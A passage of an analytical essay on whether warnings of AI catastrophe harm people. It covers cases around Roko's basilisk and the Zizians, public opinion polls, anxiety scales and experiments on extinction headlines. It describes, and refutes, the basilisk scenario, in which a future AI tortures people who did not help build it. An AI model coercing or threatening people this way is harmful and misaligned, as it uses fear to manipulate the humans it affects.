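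A commenter under Bensinger's essay had the impression that the person who was so upset felt extremely strong emotions and was prone to anxiety and obsession. This second-hand impression is no basis for a diagnosis, but it fits what later cases suggest about who is at risk.

### Silence or refutation

Moderators, teachers, editors and others who oversee discussions have a difficult choice when a frightening idea comes up. Removing it suggests that it is true, and refuting it introduces it to people who had never heard of it.

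The basilisk is the usual example of censorship going wrong. One commenter under Bensinger's essay argued that censorship on the internet is likely to fail because the author can post elsewhere and other people can have the same thought, and recommended working out a defence instead. Another user objected that people only hear about the censorship that fails, so they cannot know how often it succeeds. The user's example was a large technology forum on Reddit, where a bot deleted every post about Tesla for more than a year before anyone noticed.

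That is a good objection, and it suggests that the ban backfired because of how Yudkowsky imposed it. Many people had already read the post when he deleted it, and his angry public scolding beforehand had made them curious. Bensinger similarly argued that if Yudkowsky thought somebody might repair the argument, he should not have chosen that moment for a public lesson, and that once the argument looked harmless, continuing the ban was a poor way to teach people about real information hazards.

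Refuting the basilisk also has drawbacks. Yudkowsky was somewhat reluctant to write his 2014 explanation, because telling people why an argument fails also tells them what they would have to fix. He said there were further obstacles to the basilisk but deliberately left them out. This is little comfort to an already frightened reader, who cannot check undisclosed reasons and may take the secrecy as a bad sign. The user who feared the basilisk in the 2026 LessWrong discussion listed these reasons among the main grounds for the forum's confidence, but then suspected that Yudkowsky had mentioned them only to stop people from thinking about the subject.

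A reasonable compromise is to publish a refutation where worried people will look for it, without promoting it to everyone else. LessWrong eventually did roughly this. It lifted the ban and wrote a reference page, and in 2023 its moderator Raemon added the essay for people who were already anxious.

The dilemma is less severe for ordinary warnings about AI. Yudkowsky could argue that readers had nothing to gain from hearing about the basilisk, whereas public knowledge of misalignment might help prevent a disaster by leading to better laws or more research. Anyone who wants to suppress these warnings to spare people distress has to weigh that distress against the possible benefit. Refuting a warning in public also does little extra harm when it is already widely known. When Marcus told readers that they need not worry about the scenario Coxon had described to the broadcaster Anderson Cooper,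 most of them had probably already heard it.

### People who ask for reassurance

By 2023 the moderators of LessWrong were seeing a new user worried about the basilisk, or something like it, about once a month. In *Worrying less about acausal extortion*, Raemon writes that the newcomer would usually explain the fear, other users would explain why it was mistaken, and the newcomer would come back with a special case that nobody had addressed. Raemon had never found an explanation that fully satisfied these users. He thought many of them were in a loop in which worrying about the question strengthened the anxiety that made it seem urgent.

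The 2026 discussion followed much the same pattern. The user asked for one reasonably clear reason not to worry and received more than a dozen replies. One reply, about why cooperative agents should be more powerful than hostile ones, made the user feel "slightly better", and the user immediately asked for the details. The user told another participant about hoping for a completely new reason, and asked whether there were any more. As that conversation was ending, the user was disappointed that it had only identified where the two disagreed.

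The same user then argued in a long post that the basilisk might work on humans after all. As part of the argument, the user said that many people remain deeply disturbed by the idea despite all the refutations, and took this as a sign that threatening people could be worthwhile. Exaggerated reports of panic can therefore do harm that the people who spread them may not have considered, because a frightened reader can treat other people's fear as evidence that the threat is effective. That fear is poor evidence, because a future AI would gain from people who helped to build it, and most frightened people don't seem to help.

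Elias Aboujaoude, who runs a clinic for obsessive-compulsive disorder at Stanford, described a similar pattern in an interview with Crisis Now. He said that doubt is a common obsession in the disorder and that patients seek reassurance to deal with it. He was talking about chatbots, which he believed were reinforcing the habit in some patients and perhaps causing new symptoms in others. Nobody can diagnose a stranger from forum posts, and plenty of people ask repeated questions out of curiosity. But if reassurance-seeking keeps this fear going, answering each new objection is unlikely to end it, however good the answers are. The chatbots people already use, which will answer the same question again and again, could then make the fear of future AI worse.

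Raemon similarly advised sleep, exercise, time with friends, and an hour or two of conversation with someone who will take the problem seriously. He guessed that depression or anxiety needing medical attention was relevant in more than 30% of the cases where the worry had lasted over a month. He admitted that he had never seen anyone go from being very worried to not being worried, and that he didn't know what works. He did know roughly 100 people who take the underlying theory seriously and live quite normally, so the belief alone is evidently not enough to cause distress.

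In another online discussion, someone distressed by AI risk in general reported that their mood improved when they deliberately avoided the topic, although their beliefs about the danger stayed the same. One person's experience proves little, but it suggests that time spent thinking about a danger may affect people's distress separately from how likely they think the danger is.

### The basilisk as implicit religion

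The anthropologist Beth Singler looks to the community rather than the individual for an explanation. In *Roko’s Basilisk or Pascal’s?* she treats the episode as a case of implicit religion, in which people who don't consider themselves religious hold commitments that take a religious form. She examines how the thought experiment draws on older religious arguments, how the community reacted, and the expectation that the coming superintelligence will be a being with intentions. Singler finds this notable because the people involved were openly atheist, derided religion and wanted to perfect human rationality.

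Her reading helps explain why a refutation may not bring relief. The basilisk resembles a god that can see into people's minds and punishes them after death for what they failed to do. Some believers who fear hell worry that their doubts are themselves a sin, and the frightened LessWrong user similarly worried about having thought too much to escape, so examining the fear feels dangerous in both cases.

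Bensinger's essay contains a partial objection: he suspected that so many writers misread Mijic's argument as a call to serve the AI partly because they were tempted to turn an odd idea into the nearest religious trope. This is a fair complaint about the popular retellings, but Singler also studies how people responded, and a response can have a religious form even if the original argument did not. However, her analysis of texts cannot establish what any particular reader felt, and a belief's resemblance to religion does not show that it is false.

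### The Zizians

The most alarming case involves Ziz LaSota, a blogger who gathered a small group of followers, called the Zizians in the press, from the fringes of the same community. The New York Times reported in 2025 that LaSota had been preoccupied with the basilisk, and quoted a passage from her blog. She had come to believe that if she kept trying to save the world, a coalition of all unfriendly AIs would have her "tortured until the end of the universe".

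Mijic's threat was punishment for doing too little, whereas LaSota feared punishment for trying to bring about a good future. The LessWrong user had concluded that a rational person should speed up AI development. The same kind of reasoning can frighten people into contradictory plans, so nobody can predict what someone will do just from knowing that they believe in such threats.

Prosecutors have charged several people associated with the group over killings in California and Vermont. The dead include a landlord who had been in a rent dispute with some of them and a Border Patrol agent shot during a traffic stop. Those circumstances suggest motives more immediate than fear of a future AI. LaSota's blog is good evidence of what she feared when she wrote it, but not that the fear caused the killings or that the people charged shared it. Even if an attacker explicitly cited that fear, its role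 would remain uncertain, because people can adopt a grand cause to justify violence they commit for other reasons.

Anna Salamon, who directs the Center for Applied Rationality, told the New York Times that there was an "all-or-nothing thing", in which AI either brings utopia or literally kills everybody, and that this was already some of the way towards the dynamics of a doomsday cult. Her remark concerns the ordinary warning about AI more than the basilisk, and it carries weight because she and her organisation belong to the community it criticises. If everything is at stake, almost any sacrifice or breach of the rules can look small. But many thousands of people have heard the all-or-nothing version and very few have joined anything like the Zizians, so other factors, such as isolation, a domineering leader or a previous quarrel, must matter more.

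### Therapists after September 2026

In the weeks after Coxon resigned and Hubinger gave his estimate, several therapists told journalists that clients were bringing fears about AI to their sessions. Coleman (2026) gathered two of these accounts in *AI anxiety has entered the therapy chat*. Candice Thompson, a therapist in Silicon Valley, told the New York Times that such worries were now a regular part of her working day, including among clients outside the technology industry, and that she had never seen an existential threat like this in her career. Mark Wilkes wrote in Deseret News of "techistential dread", a kind of vertigo about whether the next advance will help people or harm them.

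Neither account establishes that people were afraid of extinction. "Existential" can refer to the end of humanity or to the meaning of one's own life, and the second is a common worry. Futurism's *People Being Replaced by AI Are Suffering a Deep Sense of Worthlessness* describes how readers and past clients of Elaine Ryan, a psychologist in Ireland, kept asking her where they fit now and what they had to offer that AI did not. In October a reader wrote to an advice column in Seven Days, a Vermont newspaper, about dread of AI replacing humans. The Reverend (2026), in *Am I Being Alarmist About Artificial Intelligence?*, advised on how to think about new technology and when to take a break from the news.

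The difference matters for the critics' case because they count the loss of a job or a sense of purpose among present harms. Less talk of extinction would not remove people's fear of these losses, and might leave more room for it in the news.

Therapists are also an unusual source because they see people who have sought help and can pay for it, and Thompson practises where the AI industry is concentrated. Some of the coverage also has a commercial origin. KIRO 7's *Survey* (2026) reproduces advice from Thriveworks, which sells therapy and benefits if more people seek it for their worries. The advice to keep a journal, challenge negative thoughts and concentrate on human experiences is unobjectionable, but no figures support Coleman's forecast that the number of anxious clients will probably rise exponentially.

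### Changed lives and missing comparisons

Some people have changed their plans because of the more ordinary warning that AI could kill everyone. One student who entered MIT in 2023 told Forbes two years later that they had left, partly out of concern that advanced AI might do so before they graduated, and had gone to work with the Center for AI Safety. Coxon gave the danger as a reason for leaving a well-paid job. Critics could call these decisions a harm caused by alarm, though they may be sensible if the warning is right. The basilisk, however, gave nobody a good reason to act, so the nightmares it caused in 2010 had no benefit.

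Cases like these show that frightening AI scenarios can hurt people. The harm can come from repeatedly searching for certainty, taking secrecy as confirmation, and holding beliefs that make ordinary life seem trivial.

These case reports cannot show what share of people who encounter the basilisk are frightened by it. One new user a month is about a dozen a year, but that counts only people who post on one forum, and believing in the basilisk discourages people from mentioning it. The number of people who have come across the idea is also unknown, though it must be large after a decade of comics, songs and television.

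It is just as hard to tell what would have happened to these people if they had never heard of the basilisk. Raemon asks his readers to consider that they may already have been anxious for an unrelated reason and settled on the basilisk as the explanation. Someone like that might have spent the same sleepless month worrying about an illness or a war. For someone else, the idea may have been the whole cause. Telling the two apart would require comparing them with similar people who never came across the idea, and a case report has no such group.

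## Surveys of fear about AI and its link to distress

Case reports cannot show how many people fear AI doom. Surveys of the general public can help, but "fear of AI" in a headline may mean any of three things: belief that AI could destroy humanity, distress such as recurring dread or worry, or impairment from that distress, such as sleeping badly, doing worse at work or avoiding other people. People can hold the belief without being distressed, just as many think a nuclear war is possible but rarely think about it. Critics who say the warnings hurt people are talking about distress and impairment, whereas most polls measure belief.

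### How many people expect AI to destroy humanity

Yahoo/YouGov (2025) surveyed 1,770 US adults from 23 to 27 October 2025 and asked how likely several predictions about AI were to come true "at some point in the future". For the prediction that AI will destroy humanity, 20% answered very likely and 34% somewhat likely, a total of 53% after rounding. The other 47% thought it unlikely.

Other answers in the same survey suggest that many respondents had no settled view. 61% thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence, and 63% thought it likely that AI would become so intellectually advanced that humans could no longer control it. Those figures add up to 124%, so at least about a quarter of respondents called both likely. Only 47% expected AI to have a mostly negative effect on humanity, fewer than the 53% who expected it to destroy humanity. The results for the predictions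 include no "not sure" answers, although 13% gave that answer about AI's overall effect on humanity. Some of the 53% may have had no opinion but had to pick a side.

Pollsters asked about AI's dangers again in September 2026, after Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's estimate. The London polling company Public First surveyed 2,064 US adults for Politico from 13 to 15 September. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% said it was almost certain that advanced AI would destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported on 18 September that most Americans worry AI models will act on their own to harm people. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, 73% were concerned that future AI systems could threaten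 human survival, including 38% who were very concerned.

Earlier polls by YouGov and by the magazine The Argument used other wordings, and the results vary widely.

| Poll | What people were asked about | Share agreeing |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 2023 | Concern that AI will cause the end of the human race | 46% |
| Yahoo/YouGov, October 2025 | Likelihood that AI will destroy humanity | 53% |
| YouGov, March 2026 | Concern that *a technology* will cause the end of the human race | 41% |
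| The Argument, May–June 2026 (voters) | Likelihood of extinction by AI | About a quarter |
| Public First, September 2026 | At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 63% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Concern that AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% |

Opinion may have shifted between these dates, but differences in wording probably explain much of the spread. A person who puts the chance of extinction at 1% could honestly tell Quinnipiac that they are somewhat concerned about a potential threat, and tell The Argument that extinction is unlikely. The March 2026 result is also odd because concern about technology in general ending the human race was lower than the 2023 figure for AI alone. AI is one of those technologies, so the broader concern should be at least as common.

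Survey respondents also call dramatic possibilities likely fairly readily. In YouGov's 2023 poll, 44% said AI was likely to end the human race, compared with 70% for nuclear weapons and 25% for an alien invasion. Since a quarter called extinction by aliens likely, some of those who said the same of AI probably don't hold the belief very firmly.

YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares answers to the same question from 2023 and September 2026, which makes the comparison more reliable. The share concerned about AI causing the end of humanity rose from 42% to 61% among liberals but barely changed among conservatives, going from 45% to 44%. More warnings therefore do not always produce more concern. President Trump had dismissed the warnings, and conservatives may have followed his lead. The political divide may also be fairly new, because Clearer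 Thinking's study of 16 worries about AI, using data from October 2025, found that political alignment had no significant effect on overall concern.

Not everyone who expects an AI catastrophe has misalignment in mind. Someone who agrees that AI will destroy humanity may be picturing a war or an engineered disease. When Quinnipiac University Poll asked respondents which worried them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents.

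### General concern about AI

Other surveys cover AI as a whole. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that 52% of 3,488 US adults surveyed from 22 to 28 June 2026 were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. Another 37% were equally concerned and excited, and 9% were more excited than concerned.

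Nearly all of that rise took place between 2022 and 2023, when the figure went from 38% to 52%, and it has hardly changed since. Chatbots and extinction warnings both became widely known in that period, so either could explain the timing. Only among adults under 30 has concern kept rising, from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026. Worry about jobs is a likely reason, since 73% of this group now expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, up from 61% in 2024.

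Gallup (2026) found a less steady trend. The share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. The dip would be hard to explain if warnings of doom had been steadily frightening the public since 2023.

People also tend to see AI as more dangerous to society than to individuals. In an October 2025 survey of 2,519 US adults (University of Wisconsin–Madison, 2026), 48.6% called AI very or extremely risky for society, but only 34.7% said the same about the average American. Similarly, 47% of the Yahoo/YouGov respondents expected AI to have a mostly negative effect on humanity, and 32% expected one on their own life. People may be less troubled by a danger that seems distant than their answers about humanity suggest.

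### From belief to distress

News reports often skip this distinction. Landymore (2026) covered the Politico poll for the magazine Futurism under the headline *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*. But Public First had asked people how large the risk was, and an answer of "moderate" doesn't show that someone is terrified.

Many people who think AI is likely to cause human extinction seem fairly calm about it. In The Argument's poll of 3,008 voters, about a quarter called extinction by AI likely, but only 6% of all those polled ranked AI among their two most important issues. This evidence is indirect, because a person can be badly frightened and still vote on the cost of living, especially if no candidate offers to do anything about AI. But if a quarter of the electorate were badly frightened of extinction, more than 6% would probably rank AI that high.

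One in four Americans said they felt anxious about AI in a Thriveworks survey that asked directly about feelings, the radio station K99.1FM reported in September 2026. That is well below the share who see a risk to humanity in most of the recent polls. The survey is weak evidence, however, because Thriveworks has a commercial interest, and some of the anxiety may be about jobs.

A better survey would ask the same people, in separate questions, what they believe and how they feel. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, came close in April 2023, when it asked 2,444 US adults about their worry over AI's negative effects and, separately, about the risk of extinction within 10 and within 50 years. The time limits also help, because people have less reason to be distressed by a disaster they expect in five centuries than by one they expect before their children grow up.

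### The Artificial Intelligence Anxiety Scale

Psychological researchers usually measure AI anxiety with questionnaires. The main one is the Artificial Intelligence Anxiety Scale, which Wang and Wang developed in English. It has 21 statements, divided into four parts. People rate each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), and the ratings are added up to give a score from 21 to 147.

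| Part | Statements | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | 8 | Learning to use AI products, taking a course, reading the manual, falling behind |
| Job replacement | 6 | Losing jobs to AI, and becoming lazy or dependent on it |
| Sociotechnical blindness | 4 | Misuse, unspecified problems, AI getting out of control and malfunctioning, robots becoming autonomous |
| AI configuration | 3 | Finding humanlike AI eerie, intimidating or frightening |

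None of the statements mentions death or extinction. The two closest are about AI getting out of control and robots becoming autonomous, and a person thinking of a faulty car might agree with the first.

This kind of fear adds little to the total score. Suppose a woman's only worry about AI is a terror that humans will lose control of it. If she gives the highest rating to all four statements in the third part and the lowest to the other 17, she scores 45. A man who thinks human extinction by AI is absurd, but dreads new software, unemployment and humanlike robots, could give the opposite ratings and score 123, which would rank him as far more anxious about AI than her.

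The label "sociotechnical blindness" also implies that the fear is irrational. The term refers to overlooking how much AI depends on the people who make and run it, and in the theory behind the scale, this kind of confusion is one cause of AI anxiety. But one of the four statements in that part of the scale is about misuse, which already happens, and a person can fear it without being confused about anything. A high score therefore cannot show that the fear is irrational.

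### AI anxiety, depression and life satisfaction

*Translation and validation of the artificial intelligence anxiety scale in German* (Hajek, Zwar and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 3,270 adults aged 18 to 74 in Germany in January 2025. The mean score was 69.6, or about 3.3 per statement, which is slightly toward disagreement with the scale's statements. Scores varied widely (standard deviation 32.6). Women, older adults, divorced or widowed people, retired people and people with little education had the highest averages. Fear of losing their own jobs cannot explain the retired people's scores.

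The same people answered standard questionnaires on their mental health and well-being. Hajek and colleagues found that people with more AI anxiety tended to have somewhat more symptoms of general anxiety (a correlation of 0.34) and depression (0.32), and to be slightly less satisfied with their lives (−0.16). Correlations run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning that two scores have no straight-line relationship.

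Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two scores have in common. AI anxiety shares about 12% of its variation with general anxiety, 10% with depression, and less than 3% with life satisfaction. So many people have high AI anxiety but few symptoms, or severe symptoms but little fear of AI.

Even these modest links may be partly an artefact. All 21 statements are scored in the same direction, so people who tend to agree with any statement score high, and they may also report more symptoms on the next questionnaire. The sample matched the German population in age, sex and region, but Hajek and colleagues warn that it may differ in other ways, such as interest in the topic. The polling company sent 28,886 invitations, and only about one in nine led to a usable response.

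The bigger limitation for the case against doom warnings is that the scale measures unease about AI in general, including its instruction manuals. People who felt this unease were somewhat more anxious and depressed, but the study does not show whether the same is true of people who expect AI to cause human extinction.

### The Saudi survey of existential anxiety

In an early study, *Existential anxiety about artificial intelligence (AI)*, Alkhalifah, Bedaiwi and colleagues (2024) surveyed 300 people in Saudi Arabia between July and December 2023. They reported that 96% had a fear of death connected with recent advances in AI, 92.7% had anxiety about meaninglessness, and 93% had anxiety about condemnation.

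These figures are far too high to take at face value. Alkhalifah and colleagues took an existing questionnaire of 13 yes-or-no statements about death, fate, guilt and the meaning of life, and only added a phrase about recent AI development to the start of each. One statement is "I often think about death, and this causes me anxiety." Someone who has always feared death could easily say yes without thinking about AI. To find out whether AI added anything, the researchers would have had to give some people the original statements and compare the answers.

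Other results raise more doubts. Nearly half of the participants (47.7%) said they were unaware of recent AI developments such as ChatGPT, so it is hard to see how those developments could have frightened almost everyone. And 38.3% agreed that they were not anxious about death because they were prepared for it. Since only 4% of participants were not classed as fearing death, at least a third must have been classed that way despite saying they were not anxious about it. Only 17.7% agreed with "I know life has meaning", a figure so low that participants may have misread the statements, which were in English, or the published table may contain a mistake.

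The researchers recruited people through social media, and half of them were in their twenties. They excluded anyone who reported a diagnosed mental illness so that existing disorders wouldn't distort the results, but this also removed some of the people most likely to be harmed by frightening ideas. Because the study came so early, it mainly shows what a better study would need. It cannot support a claim that fear of AI doom is nearly universal.

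### Loneliness, neuroticism and views of doom

In June 2023, Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano recruited 402 US adults online and asked them more directly about doom. *Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that most participants disagreed with statements such as "I worry that AI will take over the world". They also took tests of personality, loneliness and social skills. Lonelier people and those higher in neuroticism (a tendency towards worry and other negative emotions) had less favourable views of AI's large-scale impact. People who were sociable, agreeable, high in self-esteem or at ease with technology had more favourable views.

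Hedrih's headline is in the present tense, but respondents answered the survey in the month after the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction. Their answers are consistent with the 46% that YouGov found that year, but are weak evidence of opinion after September 2026. The sample was also small, and people who answer online surveys for money may be more comfortable with technology than average.

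The link between fear of AI and loneliness and neuroticism is not evidence against the warnings themselves, though critics could use it to argue that doom scenarios appeal to unhappy people. Anxious people also worry more about heart disease, which is real. But the link is a reason to issue warnings carefully, because the people most likely to take a frightening message to heart may be the least able to cope with it.

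### Why correlations cannot identify the cause

If people who believe in AI doom are more anxious than others, there are at least three possible explanations. Warnings about AI might make people anxious. Anxious people might find the warnings more convincing, or look for them more often. Something else, such as isolation or losing a job, might also make people both anxious and gloomy about AI.

A correlation can be misleading, as a made-up example shows. Of 1,000 people, 200 were anxious before they heard anything about AI. Warnings about AI make nobody more anxious, but anxious people believe them more readily, so the warnings convince 60% of the anxious people and 40% of the others.

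| | Believe the warnings | Do not believe them | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anxious** | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| **Not anxious** | 320 | 480 | 800 |
| **Total** | 440 | 560 | 1,000 |

A pollster who surveyed these people afterwards would find that 27% of believers were anxious, compared with 14% of non-believers. Believing the warnings would seem to have roughly doubled the risk of anxiety, even though it had no effect.

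The real studies cannot rule out this pattern. Hajek and colleagues surveyed people only once, so they cannot tell whether fear of AI or distress came first, and they did not ask what warnings people had heard. Following the same people over several years would help, especially if researchers had measured their anxiety before a wave of warnings such as the one in September 2026. Randomised experiments can give stronger evidence because the researcher decides who sees a warning.

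The same limits apply to defenders of the warnings. A weak correlation does not prove that the warnings are harmless, because they might seriously harm a small group, as the case reports suggest, while barely changing average distress.

### What psychiatrists make of it

In *Artificial intelligence anxiety*, a research review for psychiatrists, Jo (2026) writes that AI anxiety is not an established diagnosis and that evidence of it causing psychiatric symptoms remains limited. Jo therefore treats it as a source of stress that can worsen existing vulnerabilities and sometimes trigger symptoms. This is a reasonable working view for a clinic, though it goes somewhat further than the surveys can prove.

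Jo divides AI anxiety into five kinds: fear of failing to keep up, fear of losing a job or role, distrust of AI systems and loss of control over them, unease about the boundary between humans and machines, and fear of a catastrophic future. Only the last corresponds to warnings about extinction. Jo thinks imagined scenarios, media coverage and warnings from prominent experts may strengthen this fear. That is plausible, since nobody has experienced human extinction and people can only imagine it or hear about it from others. The hypothesis would support the critics if researchers confirmed it, but they have not yet done so, and there is no estimate of how large the effect is.

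The review also recommends that clinicians check for impairment by asking whether the fear disturbs a patient's sleep, work or studies, leads them to withdraw from other people, or brings on suicidal thoughts. They should also find out whether the patient keeps searching for information about AI or uses chatbots for reassurance. None of the polls above included such questions about AI, so neither they nor the therapists' accounts from September 2026 show how many people the fear of extinction impairs.

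### When distress is needless

Jo advises clinicians to separate valid concern from fear that is persistently out of proportion to the actual threat. This is manageable for some fears. A clinician can ask a translator who is afraid of losing work to AI about their recent income and the market for translation, and can point out to someone afraid of Roko's basilisk that the threat gives them no good reason to act.

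It is harder to judge whether fear of extinction is disproportionate, because experts disagree so much about the size of the threat. Hubinger puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%, while Mitchell considers it very unlikely. The same level of worry might therefore look disproportionate if Mitchell is right and restrained if Hubinger is. Therapists have no special knowledge that would settle the dispute, and a questionnaire can't settle it either.

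Critics who call the distress needless may mean either that the danger is not real or that the distress does no good. A patient with a dangerous heart condition is right to believe they are in danger, but panic attacks will not make them safer, and a doctor would treat the panic as well as the heart. A person who has stopped sleeping over AI also needs help, whether or not Hubinger is right. The treatments Jo lists include acceptance-based approaches, which help people live with a worry without first disproving it.

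Conversely, a mistaken belief may cause no distress. If AI poses no threat to human survival, most of the 53% in the Yahoo/YouGov poll are wrong, but that alone does not mean anyone has suffered.

Some worry is also useful. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development. If the danger is real, such concern could help reduce it. But people need only believe the risk is serious to support a law, and losing sleep over it doesn't help. Even if their warnings are right, people who warn about AI have good reason to try to inform the public without frightening it more than necessary.

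## Experiments on the effects of extinction warnings

Unlike surveys, randomised experiments can show whether warnings about AI cause worry. If enough people are randomly assigned to read a warning or not, the two groups start out alike on average, so any clear difference afterwards comes from the warning. Researchers have used this method mainly to test whether warnings distract from present harms, and much less to test whether they cause distress.

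### The finite pool of worry

The distraction claim is more plausible if people have a limited capacity for worry. According to this idea, which psychologists call the finite pool of worry, people who become more worried about one threat worry less about others. Someone who starts to fear extinction by AI would then worry less about fraud or biased hiring software.

Elke Weber developed the idea in the 1990s to explain why concern about the environment rises and falls. It seemed to fit the recession that began in 2008, when more people doubted that climate change was real or serious.

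The pandemic allowed a stricter test. *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions* (Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues, 2021) reports surveys of the same 1,858 UK residents in April 2019 and June 2020, about three months into lockdown. Three of four ratings of the seriousness of climate change did not change significantly, and the fourth, on how serious it was for respondents and their families, fell by only 0.1 on a five-point scale. Respondents also became very slightly more convinced that climate change was real and that humans were causing it. Asked which was the bigger threat to the world's future, 55% chose climate change and 33% chose COVID-19.

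The share of tweets with a UK location that contained the word "climate" did fall by more than half, from 0.145% in the year before the pandemic to 0.064% from March to August 2020. Some researchers therefore distinguish worry from attention. *Examining evidence for the finite pool of worry* tests for both a finite pool of worry and a finite pool of attention, in which more attention to one threat means less for others. According to *Finite pool of worry and emotions in climate change tweets during COVID-19*, survey research seems to favour the finite pool of attention, because attention to climate change fell while worry held steady or even grew.

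This distinction matters for the distraction claim because present harms could drop out of the news or off a legislator's agenda without anyone caring less about them.

*Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a review of research on young people's mental health, calls the findings on finite worry mixed. Some studies have found that worry about climate change falls during wars. The British survey was not an experiment, and a third of the original respondents did not return for the second round. School strikes and Australian wildfires between the two rounds may also have offset some of the pandemic's effect. Evensen and colleagues suggest that climate change had become a permanent part of many people's pool of worry. Concern about biased algorithms is newer and may be easier to displace, so the best test is one about AI itself.

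### Three experiments with news headlines

The largest such test comes from Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. The first included 3,000 Americans in February 2024, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and the third 4,800 Americans in June. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered all three, recording their predictions before collecting the data.

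Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned each participant to one of four groups. One group read five headlines, each followed by the article's opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second read five about immediate harms, a third read five about benefits, and the control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the results.

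Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In the first experiment, they rated how likely AI was to cause each outcome or be capable of causing it. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this measure might mix up two things, so in the second experiment they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be if it happened. The third experiment used all three measures. The table gives the average change in ratings among people who read the extinction headlines.

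| What participants rated | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 | | +0.12* |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | | +0.36* | +0.07* |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | | −0.42* | +0.11* |

\* Not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

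The correction is necessary because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 predictions, and at the usual 5% threshold, three or four would look significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect.

The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Most ratings of immediate harm also rose slightly, though they should have fallen if people had only a finite amount of worry. In the first experiment, the rise in AI's perceived capability to cause immediate harm was significant, perhaps because the headlines made AI seem more powerful in general.

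One result favours the critics, but a larger experiment did not reproduce it. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter less if they happened, by 0.42 points out of ten. This narrowly missed significance after correction (an adjusted *p* of 0.051, against a threshold of 0.05). The larger third experiment repeated the question and found a small change in the opposite direction. Its published figures imply a margin of error from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4. A large drop in concern is therefore unlikely, though a very small one remains possible.

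In the third experiment, people in every group, including those who had read about extinction, also considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

### What the headlines leave open

The participants read five headlines once and gave their ratings in the same session. A newspaper reader in September 2026 saw the same kind of story every day for weeks. Repeated exposure could produce an effect that a single reading doesn't, or people could get used to the warnings and stop reacting.

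The rating scales also did not make participants choose between risks. Someone can rate both extinction and fraud eight out of ten but have time to volunteer for only one cause. Extinction warnings might therefore draw time and money away from present harms without changing people's stated concern about them. Hoes and Gilardi asked some participants to sign a petition for responsible AI development, but the main article reports only the ratings.

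The sample is another limitation. Hoes and Gilardi recruited people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and balanced them for ideology and gender. They did not claim that the sample fully represented either country.

In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of alertness to present problems. This is a fair reading of the experiments, which are good evidence against the idea that hearing about extinction makes an individual care less about present harms. The experiments did not cover editors, funders or governments, and *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people attribute human qualities to AI, makes the same reservation.

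### Which messages people find compelling

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of warning by making people choose between them. The researchers surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025, using 18 short messages they had written, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each respondent answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the respondent picked the most and the least compelling as a reason to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. On average, each person saw each message about three times.

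Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by messages about children. Existential risk scored lowest overall and was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups. It did best among people aged 18 to 24, who ranked it fourth of six.

If extinction warnings lose out to concerns about jobs and children whenever the two are compared directly, they seem unlikely to push those concerns out of people's minds, contrary to the distraction claim. The result also means that people who issue the warnings to win public support may be choosing one of the least effective ways to do so.

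Trippenbach and colleagues suggest three possible reasons. People tend to avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate how fast exponential growth proceeds, and engage less with dangers they cannot connect to their own lives. Research in other fields supports each explanation, but Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that any of them applies to AI.

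The test also has weaknesses. It ranks messages against each other and has no control group that saw none of them, so even the lowest-ranked theme might move people somewhat. With only three messages per theme, one badly worded message can substantially lower the average. Without a poorly performing message about AI as a therapist, the mental health theme's score would have risen to about zero, the middle of the scale. Respondents also had to judge which messages would move them, and such judgments are not always accurate.

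The researchers also had a stake in the subject. Two of the four came from the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI, and the others from the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, a policy organisation. They accept that AI could cause extinction, so they had no obvious reason to want extinction messages to fail. But the result does support the strategy they recommend, which is to campaign on everyday harms first in the hope that the resulting laws, such as compulsory testing before release, will also reduce the larger danger. An independent replication would help, especially since the test took place almost a year before Coxon and Hubinger made the subject front-page news.

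### The missing experiment on distress

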